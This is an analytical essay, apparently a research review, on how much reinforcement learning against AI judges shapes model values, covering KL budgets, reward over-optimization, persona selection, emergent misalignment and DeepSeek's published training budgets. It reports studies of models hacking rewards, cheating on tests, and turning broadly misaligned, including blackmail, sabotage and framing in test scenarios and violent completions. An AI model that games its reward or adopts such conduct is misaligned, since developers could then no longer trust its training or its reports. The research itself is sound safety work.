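
Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers may do more. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies if developers divide a run into $k$ equal stages and refresh the judge before each one. Assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances add up, the formula gains a term:

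$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

The peak then moves to $k$ times the old distance, or $k^2$ times the old KL divergence. With $b = 0.4$, a single refresh halfway through would raise the best budget from 20 nats to 80. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they expected it to fail when the stages become very short. But the calculation shows how refreshing the judge during training could justify a much longer run.

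### Random errors and systematic ones

A judge can be weak because its scores are noisy or because it consistently overrates certain answers, and these faults call for opposite budgets. If a judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of score brings on average this much true quality:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

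If the judge's error and true quality have equal variances, half of every point gained in the judge's score is real improvement. True quality then never falls, no matter how far training raises that score. Since gold scores did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues concluded that their judges must have had other faults. They mainly attributed the fall to answers unlike those the judges were trained on. For example, a judge may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

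Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a stronger result that favors the budget side. If the judge's errors are independent of true quality and extreme errors are exponentially rare, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, as long as quality has no ceiling. If extreme errors are more common than that, a KL penalty can fail completely. For example, suppose the reference model gives a certain worthless answer once in a billion times, and the judge overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time raises its average reward by 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference model.

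This second case may be avoidable. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with extreme values being rare. A reward with fixed limits, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, rules the problem out. The independence condition is harder to meet, and Kwa and colleagues think real judges violate it.

The case for a small budget is strongest when a judge's systematic errors are rare. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can look excellent on ordinary answers and still be dangerous to train against. In a version of its example, a model answers well 99.9% of the time, and the judge mistakenly scores the bad answers 1 point higher than the good ones. An expert who reviewed 1,000 ordinary answers would expect to find only one mistake. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy under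 this judge gives bad answers 0.27% of the time, and weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 raises that to 96%.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose repairing the judge before training begins. Experts label a small set of answers drawn mostly from a policy already optimized against the judge, with extra weight on its rarer answers because further training would lead the policy to them. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, but using labels on the original model's ordinary answers did not. This fits the weak-signal view well, since the same amount of optimization became safer with a better judge.

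### What a KL limit leaves uncorrected

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the main tool against over-optimization in practice. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why it is a poor substitute for a better reward. Training with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximizing the judge's score over all policies within some distance of the reference model. A stricter penalty shrinks this set, which removes good policies along with bad ones but doesn't change how the judge ranks the rest. A judge that scores the evasive answer about the café higher will still do so within any limit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about faulty checkers, because the penalty limits how much a policy changes but doesn't determine the direction of the change.

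Limiting the damage is still worthwhile. If $h$ is the size of the judge's error on an answer, then for any positive number $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

The last term depends only on the reference model, so a policy that stays close to that model can't encounter much more error than this fixed amount. When extreme errors are too common, the term is infinite and there is no guarantee, which agrees with the result of Kwa and colleagues.

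Experiments with different KL penalty weights have been discouraging. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the training judge's score at a given KL divergence without a measurable gain in the gold score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. It trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge that gives scores without reasoning first, both with no penalty and with weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to the gold judge, reward hacking was much the same in every run.

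The penalty also has drawbacks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a policy that stays near a weak reference model can't become much better than that model, while a looser penalty lets it exploit the reward's errors. This is a problem for honesty when the reference model is only superficially honest, because the penalty keeps the policy close to it. The penalty can do harm even when the reward comes from a checker. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way*, raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

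Wang, Liu and Blanchet prefer to correct the reward by adding a bonus for answers that the judge rates highly but the policy seldom gives. The bonus hedges against the judge having misranked the leading candidates. In their tests on a model with half a billion parameters, averaged over five runs, how far the policy moved mattered much less than the reward it was trained on. Ordinary GRPO reached a peak gold reward of 1.27 after the policy had moved about 39 nats, while their method reached 1.43 after about 32. A more pessimistic correction, which guards against the worst plausible reward, peaked at only 0.79 after 33 nats.

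A better signal usually seems to deserve a bigger budget, but this result also suggests that there are exceptions. The corrected reward produced a higher peak than GRPO at a smaller KL divergence, whereas lowering $b$ in Gao and colleagues' law always moves the peak to a larger one. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because the correction gets stronger as the policy moves away from its starting point, so the reward changes during the run.

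### Why a KL budget doesn't transfer between models

A developer can't assume that a KL budget that works for one model will work for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained three sizes of the Pythia language model to write summaries. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many answers. At low learning rates, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from their starting points without collapsing, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimized at similar KL divergences. With an ordinary KL penalty, the largest model trained stably and used only a small KL budget.

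Çağatan and Akgün conclude that usable KL budgets depend on the model. They ran each setting only once, so some of the middle-sized model's odd behavior may be due to chance.

They don't isolate a cause, but one may be that KL divergence measures each model's distance from its own starting point, and models start with different habits. By the earlier calculation, if one model already produces a reward hack in 1 answer out of 100, 4.6 nats are enough to make the hack universal. If another model produces it once in a million answers, that takes 13.8 nats. A limit of 5 nats would therefore keep the hack from becoming universal in the second model but not in the first.

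KL divergence may also come from different changes in different models. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting either the judge's score or true quality. The divergence is summed over the tokens in an answer, so a model that writes longer answers can diverge by more nats with the same change per token.

This seems to conflict with their finding that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But they compared only two sizes and used the same judge for both. Developers often build the reward model from the same starting model as the policy, so changing the starting model can also change the judge.

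### How the budget side can answer

The budget side can accept nearly all of this and still object to the conclusion. A weak signal may be why the budget is small, but a cause that works through the budget is still a cause. If a faulty smoke alarm leads a cook to take every dish out of the oven early, the food is undercooked because of the alarm and also because of the short cooking time. Gao and colleagues' law makes the point more exact. The table gives the gain in true quality for the earlier invented values, with each judge used at each budget:

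| Judge | 20 nats | 106 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (b = 0.4) | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| Better (b = 0.3) | 2.46 | 3.09 |

Replacing the judge without changing the budget adds 0.67. Raising the budget as well adds another 0.63, about half of the total improvement. With the weaker judge, however, the same increase in budget eliminates more than half of the gain. Training values for longer is therefore a good idea only after improving the judge.

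Experimenters can measure the four numbers in such a table by training against two judges at two budgets. No experiment will settle whether the signal is the real cause, since that mostly depends on what "real cause" means.

Developers may also stop well before the peak. If a run uses a fraction $f$ of the best KL budget, the law implies that it keeps this share of the largest possible gain:

$$\sqrt{f}\,\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln f\right)$$

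The constants $a$ and $b$ cancel, so the result is the same for any judge that follows the law. Half the best budget keeps 95% of the gain, a quarter keeps 85% and a tenth keeps 68%. When nobody knows where the peak is, a cautious developer has good reason to stop early and gives up little average quality by doing so. Budgets could therefore be much smaller than the signal requires. For instance, DeepSeek's decision to use preference rewards for only 400 steps shows that the company feared reward hacking, but not how close the training was to it.

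This is the easiest of the budget side's answers to test. Experimenters can continue a run past its usual end and track the gold score, and some recent judge-scored runs have been long enough to provide evidence. If the gold score falls soon after the usual stopping point, the judge was the constraint, but if it keeps rising for a long time, the developers were more cautious than necessary.

The flat curve is also evidence against blaming shallow values on a small budget. If half the best budget already brings 95% of the gain, the missing 5% can hardly explain the shallowness. Anyone who still blames the budget has to argue that average quality is the wrong measure. Gao and colleagues scored their policies on ordinary instructions like those used in training, and honesty under pressure or in an unfamiliar setting might improve at a different rate.

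Some evidence supports a later peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that models with smaller KL budgets rely more on simple features, such as the length of an answer. If a policy learns such shortcuts first and better habits later, its behavior in new situations could keep improving after its average score levels off.

But the peak for generalization could come earlier, because a judge's errors can generalize too. A policy that learns to flatter people about their business plans may also flatter them about their health. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run against a weak judge, HealthBench scores fell while the stronger panel's scores only leveled off. HealthBench measured the quality of medical answers, so the result is weak evidence about honesty under pressure, but it is a reason not to assume that longer training strengthens the behavior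 the judge was meant to reward.

Experimenters could test the weak-signal view by saving the policy at regular intervals during training and evaluating each version both on prompts like those in training and in situations far from them. If conduct in the distant situations kept improving after quality on the familiar prompts had started to fall, that would be evidence against the view. If the two declined together, or conduct in the distant situations declined first, more optimization against that judge would not deepen the policy's values.

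## The view that content and starting point matter more than amount

The budget argument and the weak-signal reply both assume that training builds good conduct gradually and could build it further with more steps or better scores. A third view holds instead that by the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, it can already imitate honest advisers, flatterers, con artists and fictional robots. Later training mostly picks which of these characters the model will play. On this view, a little training that clearly points to a good character could improve conduct almost everywhere, while a lot of training that fits several characters equally well might change conduct only in the situations it covers.

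### Choosing among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this theory in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to many earlier writers. Pretraining leaves a model with many hypotheses about "the Assistant", their name for the character that answers users. Each later training example counts as evidence, adding weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and taking weight from the others.

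Taken literally, this is Bayes' rule. For two possible characters, a malicious programmer and a helpful one, it gives

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{example})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{example})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(\text{example} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{example} \mid \text{helpful})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the malicious character starts with a weight of 1%. It puts a security hole in 90% of its programs, while the helpful character leaves one by accident in 5%. Each insecure program in the training data then multiplies the odds of malice by 18. The malicious character's weight rises to 15% after one example, 77% after two and 98% after three. But if the user asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security, both characters would supply it equally often, so the factor would be 1 and the odds wouldn't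 change. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why models don't become broadly misaligned after inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the bad answers in the training data but rewrite the prompts to request them.

Real training is much less efficient than Bayes' rule, taking thousands of examples. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the literal version too strong for the evidence.

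The theory also suggests how a small KL budget could allow a broad change in behavior. If a model's answers come from a mixture of characters, and one of them has a weight of 10%, then moving all the weight to that character adds at most 2.3 nats of KL divergence per answer. Making a single habit go from one in ten answers to every answer takes the same amount. But moving the weight also brings in all the character's other habits, including habits in situations that never appear in training and so never incur the KL penalty.

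Some of the evidence comes from odd generalization. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. Other evidence comes from an internal feature that researchers found in versions of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had made misaligned. The feature controls much of the bad behavior and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

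*The persona selection model* allows that training can teach new skills, and it doesn't assume that the Assistant is the same in every context. A model might settle on one character for chats and another for work with software tools. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain after the fact why the effects of training spread to other contexts or stayed narrow. To be useful in this dispute, it has to predict which training will have effects that spread.

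### Wide effects from narrow training

The best-known evidence for the third view is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about other things. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the original team had selected for interesting behavior, but only 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

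Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 5,400 coding examples, shown once each over 43 training steps. One of their test prompts was the unfinished sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Training on programming tasks had changed how the model wrote about friendship, so broad change doesn't always require a long run.

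The effect isn't reliable, though. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only two showed it in both of their training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two consistent models each have more than 200 billion parameters. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, which suggests that the starting point matters, although these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

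The timing gives some support to the budget argument. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task and was still no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. Broad misalignment appeared later. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. So these models learned the narrow task first and generalized from it only when training continued, much as should happen with good values under the budget argument.

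But the content of the training affected this timing. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Stopping early could no longer separate learning the task from becoming misaligned. Reckless medical advice is closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm, so it is also less surprising that the misalignment spread to those questions.

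Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that had better broad alignment at the same or lower training loss. This seems to conflict with the success of early stopping, but both findings may be right because loss can keep falling after a model's task score has leveled off. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards, which is fairly direct evidence that the starting point matters.

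An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) intervened on that starting point by keeping fine-tuning from using a set of the model's existing internal directions associated with personas. After two passes through the training data, the misalignment rate was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Still, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad spread as an open question and notes that measured rates for the same answers change substantially with a different judge or threshold.

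All of these experiments used imitation. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning in a production setting, which is closer to the training the budget argument concerns. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that models that learned to hack rewards in that setting became broadly misaligned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) adds that later fine-tuning meant to repair the damage failed to carry over beyond chat-like contexts. The misalignment therefore spread more widely than the repair, which counts against the hope that emergent misalignment works equally well in reverse.

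### Which training materials carry over

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* offers the most detailed comparison of materials for teaching good conduct. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's conduct training used ordinary chats without software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that, as a result, when the model had to act on its own in a dramatic scenario, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in such stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

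More of the usual training apparently wouldn't have closed the gap. Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of their later training on a smaller model, focusing on alignment data. Misbehavior fell only slightly, then leveled off early in the run.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different materials and averaged its misbehavior over three tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

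| Training material | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with answers that resist temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows involve about the same amount of training, and in both sets the model always does the right thing. In the better set, it also explains why. To produce it, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions about transparency, norms and honesty, then removed the instructions before training.

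In the advice set, the user is tempted to break a rule or get around oversight, and the model only has to give good advice. This set resembles the tests much less than the matched dilemmas do, yet it worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Most of its effect came from one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misbehavior was 19%, barely better than with no training.

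A separate automated audit tested for a wider range of misconduct. Training on the matched dilemmas did not reduce misalignment there. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, ahead of those trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of dilemmas. This is probably the study's most damaging result for the budget argument, because adding more dilemmas improved results on the matched test but still did worse on the audit than a small amount of different material.

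Amount mattered more when Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these, with an emphasis on stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the set grew to 350 million tokens. These figures cover only blackmail and come from different models, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table.

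To test whether the gains would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One received only generic fine-tuning. The other three first trained on constitutional documents and then on generic examples, examples of harmless conduct, or answers to questions about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively behaving admirably.

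The study also found a small effect of training content in reinforcement learning itself. The researchers kept the users' requests the same but varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Conduct improved faster on the three tests when training included these varied tasks, even though none of the tasks required the model to act on its own. The improvement was much smaller than the difference between good and poor written answers.

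### Predicting how far a value spreads

If content matters this much, developers need some way to tell good content from bad before they train. Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then measured how each model behaved when values came into conflict. If a model's score for some other value was $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the spread is

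$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

For example, if training on fairness raises a model's honesty score from 0.6 to 0.8, it has closed half of the remaining gap to 1, so $G$ is 0.5. A negative $G$ means that training on one value has damaged another. In one set of runs, every value had 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers, so differences in spread among those runs came from what the model learned, not how much data it saw.

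Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted the actual spread between them, with a correlation of 0.05. They predicted spread much better using the model's internal activity. For each value, they took the difference between the model's average activity on answers that support the value and on answers that oppose it. Similarity between the resulting "persona vectors" was among the best predictors, and the best methods reached a moderate correlation of 0.45. No symmetrical measure of this kind could have exceeded about 0.89, because it gives a pair of values the same score in both directions, while honesty, for example, may help fairness more than the reverse.

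In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether values that fit together are harder to dislodge. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted text into its conversations that contradicted what it had learned. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors returned to their values more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions did not significantly correlate with robustness. These results are consistent with the idea that a coherent set of values, unlike a random one, describes a recognizable character, but the experiment shows only a correlation and used no judge-scored rewards.

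Earlier training documents can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on different documents about their intended values, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. The amount of alignment training alone can't explain this difference.

### The order of training

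Starting points also differ because developers train models in stages. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the effect of order in a much simpler setting. In a small maze, an agent earns a reward for reaching an object with a certain color and shape. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on two goals in turn, with 3 million steps per stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

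The agents had fairly consistent preferences. Scores fitted to some of their choices predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned much less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would value crosses more but learn relatively little about black. Reversing the order could therefore change the final preferences considerably, even though both stages were the same length.

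If language models behave similarly, a long reasoning run could affect what later conduct training teaches. If both stages reward answers that look thorough to a grader, the second might strengthen the habit of looking thorough and add little honesty. This is a conjecture, and the maze agents are a poor model for it in one important way. Brown and Young's small image-reading networks had no pretraining, so they had no stock of characters to draw on.

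Evidence from language models also suggests that early training has lasting effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects its behavior after all later stages, including further fine-tuning on harmless tasks. In that setup, the models showed no sign of the reversion that Ji and colleagues' theory of alignment predicts. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model that has lost its alignment regains it faster during retraining if it has had similar training before. A behavioral test could miss this effect because the model looks misaligned until retraining begins.

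### Broad conduct under opposing rewards

Behavior that a model shows across many situations can still be fragile. In Anthropic's experiment, the later reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when later rewards work against the earlier training.

Researchers taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, including to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. This character training combined documents, imitation and 60 steps of reinforcement learning scored by a judge. A second run of reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but only when they were disguised as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of answering such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The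 models with character training reached 60% in the same number of steps and had roughly caught up with the original after 120. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, but those models still reached 65%.

The slower learning may have had little to do with the rule against harm, since a model whose constitution left out that rule resisted about as well. The character-trained models also seemed to retain their rules. Written reasoning that the rules didn't apply came before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's. In one case, the reason given was that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon".

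More of the character survived outside the behavior that the new rewards targeted. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The models with character training learned to cheat, but they still cheated about half as often as the original model on a set of written tasks. After the training on harmful requests, lying increased in the original model but hardly at all in the models with character training. So breadth seems to provide some protection against side effects, but much less against rewards that directly target a behavior.

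These were harsh tests. Half of the prompts in the first experiment carried the trigger, and every programming task in the second could be hacked. Khursheed and colleagues also used a single 20-billion-parameter model and trained it only once on each version of the constitution.

One of their comparisons seems to contradict Anthropic's. Three versions of the constitution gave the same rules with different reasons or none, which made little difference. But the reasons weren't much like the ethical reasoning in Anthropic's training answers. One version told the model that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and another derived them from loyalty to the United States. The result is evidence against the idea that any stated reason will help, but much weaker evidence against the idea that showing good reasoning in the answers will help.

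### What amount still explains

If a few nats of selection are enough to move a model from a dishonest character to an honest one, a few more may be enough to move it back. How easily that happens depends partly on how probable the old character remains. If a model still behaves dishonestly in 1 answer out of 20, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one dishonest answer 56% of the time, and a faulty reward can reinforce it. If dishonesty appears once in 10,000 answers, only 0.16% of groups contain an example. More optimization with a sound signal could therefore make good conduct harder to undo, even after it stops making that conduct broader. Amount would then matter less than the budget argument claims, but it would still be important for keeping good conduct stable under pressure.

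Kutasov and colleagues measured amount in tokens, which show how much text a model trained on but not how much the training changed the model. Three million tokens of advice may have changed the policy more than 85 million tokens of dilemmas did. If so, the advice had the larger optimization budget in KL terms, and the comparison would weaken the budget argument less than it seems to.

Most of the evidence for the third view comes from imitation, where the policy neither has to find good answers itself nor can exploit a judge's errors. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they give no figures. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, which used judge-scored rewards for a small share of a run, is closer to the training in dispute.

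The third view also has trouble explaining the comparison that started the argument. If later training merely selects among things a model can already do, it's unclear why reasoning should generalize better than values, since pretraining text contains both sound proofs and honest advisers. Marks and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether such training teaches anything fundamentally new. Models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining data, but some small models seem to have learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

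A more promising answer is that good role models for an AI are scarce. Fiction has many machines like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and few that are comfortable with being switched off. Correct mathematics is much easier to find. But on this answer amount still matters during pretraining, because a model can only take on a character it has learned to imitate there. The budget gap that matters could then lie partly in pretraining, where far more text demonstrates sound reasoning than shows an AI behaving well.

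## How large the gap is in published training runs

The budget argument depends on the assumption that verifiable rewards drive much more training than judges do. DeepSeek and NVIDIA, which release their models' weights, have published figures that allow a partial check. The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. DeepSeek's rule-based training was 26 times as large as its training with preference rewards by one count, but only three times as large by another that is about as defensible.

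### What the different units measure

A training step is one update to the model's weights, and the number of answers used per step varies widely between runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained to reason with rule-based rewards alone, took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. In the main stage that NVIDIA describes in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), each step used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 prompts. At that batch size, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would have taken only 1,300 steps to use the same number of answers.

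Counting sampled answers removes this difference, but answers vary in length. In the data DeepSeek used for one round of imitation training, the average mathematics answer had 6,094 tokens and the average general answer had 1,420. The same number of answers can therefore contain about four times as much text for reasoning tasks.

The runs also differ in how old the answers are when the policy learns from them. DeepSeek's policy wrote 8,192 answers per round, and the training process split them into 16 batches for 16 successive updates, whereas NVIDIA made one update per round. By the last update in a round, DeepSeek's policy was learning from answers written by a version 15 updates older. At 16 updates per round, 400 steps give the policy only 25 chances to write new answers using what it has learned.

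Compute, usually given in GPU hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), includes the processor time spent on scoring. A judge can be as large as the policy or larger, and it has to process every answer. If it compares answers in pairs, a group of 16 answers has 120 possible pairs. Matching a final number against a known result takes almost no compute by comparison. The same number of GPU hours can therefore produce fewer updates when a judge does the scoring, so the gap may look smaller in GPU hours than in steps.

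Steps, answers and compute measure training effort. KL divergence and changes in the weights measure how far that training moved the model, which may be a long way or hardly at all. KL figures need to be labeled as totals per answer or averages per token, because researchers report both. An average divergence from the reference model of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 1,000-token answer.

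### DeepSeek's budgets

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. Each step used 32 questions, so the run covered 332,800 questions, or 1.6 passes through a set of about 208,000. A program rewarded correct results and the right format.

DeepSeek built R1 to be readable and helpful as well, and trained it in two stages of reinforcement learning. The second stage ran for 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 used preference rewards. If the batch size stayed at 512, those 400 steps used 204,800 answers. This is an upper limit on how many answers the judges scored, because a program scored the reasoning problems in the same steps.

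The ratio of 26 (10,400 steps to 400) compares two different models. A fairer comparison would stay within R1 and include its first stage, which was mostly rule-based. DeepSeek's description of that stage gives the batch size and the penalty but not the number of steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1's training, which allows a rough guess. If each step took the same GPU time in both runs, R1 would have had about 4,200 steps, with about 2,500 in the first stage. The guess may well be too high, since R1-Zero's answers started out short and took little compute, while R1 began with examples of long reasoning.

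Between the two stages, DeepSeek went back to the original base model and trained it to imitate about 800,000 example answers, so none of the weight changes from the first stage carried over directly. That stage shaped the final R1 through the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples that DeepSeek drew from it. Counting only the reinforcement learning that acted on R1's own weights changes the result considerably, leaving 1,300 steps without preference rewards and 400 with them.

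| Comparison | Steps without preference rewards | Steps with them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of R1-Zero against the end of R1 | 10,400 | 400 | 26 |
| Both stages of R1, the first estimated from compute | About 3,800 | 400 | About 9.5 |
| R1's second stage only | 1,300 | 400 | 3.25 |

The middle row is probably closest to what the budget argument needs, but it is also the least certain. The last row leaves out optimization that clearly influenced R1, since a model trained to imitate a long run's outputs gains some of that run's improvement. The first row counts a run that contributed only a few thousand starting examples to R1.

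The gap is wider than any of these ratios for conduct in the narrower sense. DeepSeek's general prompts included 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 harmlessness questions, but 400 steps can cover only 12,800 questions. Even if all of those were general prompts, the policy would have seen only about 16% of the set, including about 2,000 harmlessness questions if DeepSeek sampled proportionally. R1-Zero worked on mathematics, code and logic questions about 170 times as often as this policy would have worked on harmlessness questions.

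Imitation training also shapes conduct, so it should be counted separately. In DeepSeek's 800,000 imitation examples, reasoning examples outnumbered general ones by 3.5 to 1. The reasoning examples were also much longer, so the ratio in tokens was 16 to 1. The general examples covered creative writing, factual questions and role-playing, so only some of them can have shown honest conduct under pressure. The gap therefore remains when imitation is included, although its size again depends on the unit.

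### The same penalty for both rewards

A developer could also restrict judge-scored training by raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, but DeepSeek apparently didn't. It set β to 0.001 for both R1-Zero and R1's first stage, and the second stage kept most of the earlier settings. The main change DeepSeek mentions is a lower sampling temperature. The length of the run therefore set the preference rewards apart.

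A β of 0.001 is a very light penalty. By the formula for the best penalized policy, an advantage of one point in reward would multiply the odds of a behavior by $e^{1000}$. This figure isn't exact because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but the penalty is still too weak to limit the policy in practice. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

DeepSeek loosened the penalty further by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Suppose that training reaches the best penalized policy before each replacement. The first period multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, the second multiplies the result by the same factor again, and after $k$ periods

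$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start. This is exactly the policy that a single run would reach with a fixed reference model and a penalty of β/k. Take the earlier case of a model that is frank 1% of the time, with β = 1 and a one-point advantage for frankness. With a fixed reference model, it never gets beyond 2.7%. With replacements, it reaches 60% after five periods and 99.6% after ten.

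The penalty limits how far the policy can move in any 400 steps, but the total distance can keep growing as long as training continues. R1-Zero trained for 26 such periods. R1's preference phase lasted at most one, and if the second stage kept the 400-step schedule, the reference model changed only once during the preference phase, at step 1,600. Judge-scored rewards therefore had much less opportunity to build on their own earlier effects, even with the same β.

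The lower temperature also limited what the model could learn in the preference phase. Temperature controls how often a model samples less likely options. DeepSeek reduced it from 1 to 0.7 in the second stage because higher values produced incoherent text. For a choice between two options, this raises the odds to the power 1/0.7, which turns a 1% option into a 0.14% one. A group of 16 answers would then include the rare option about 2% of the time instead of 15%. The 204,800 answers would therefore have contained far fewer examples of rare behavior than the same number sampled at temperature 1.

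### Why DeepSeek kept the preference phase short

DeepSeek had seen the reward hacking it feared in its own experiments. When it trained with the helpfulness judge, the judge's reward kept rising while performance fell on Codeforces, a programming contest site. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

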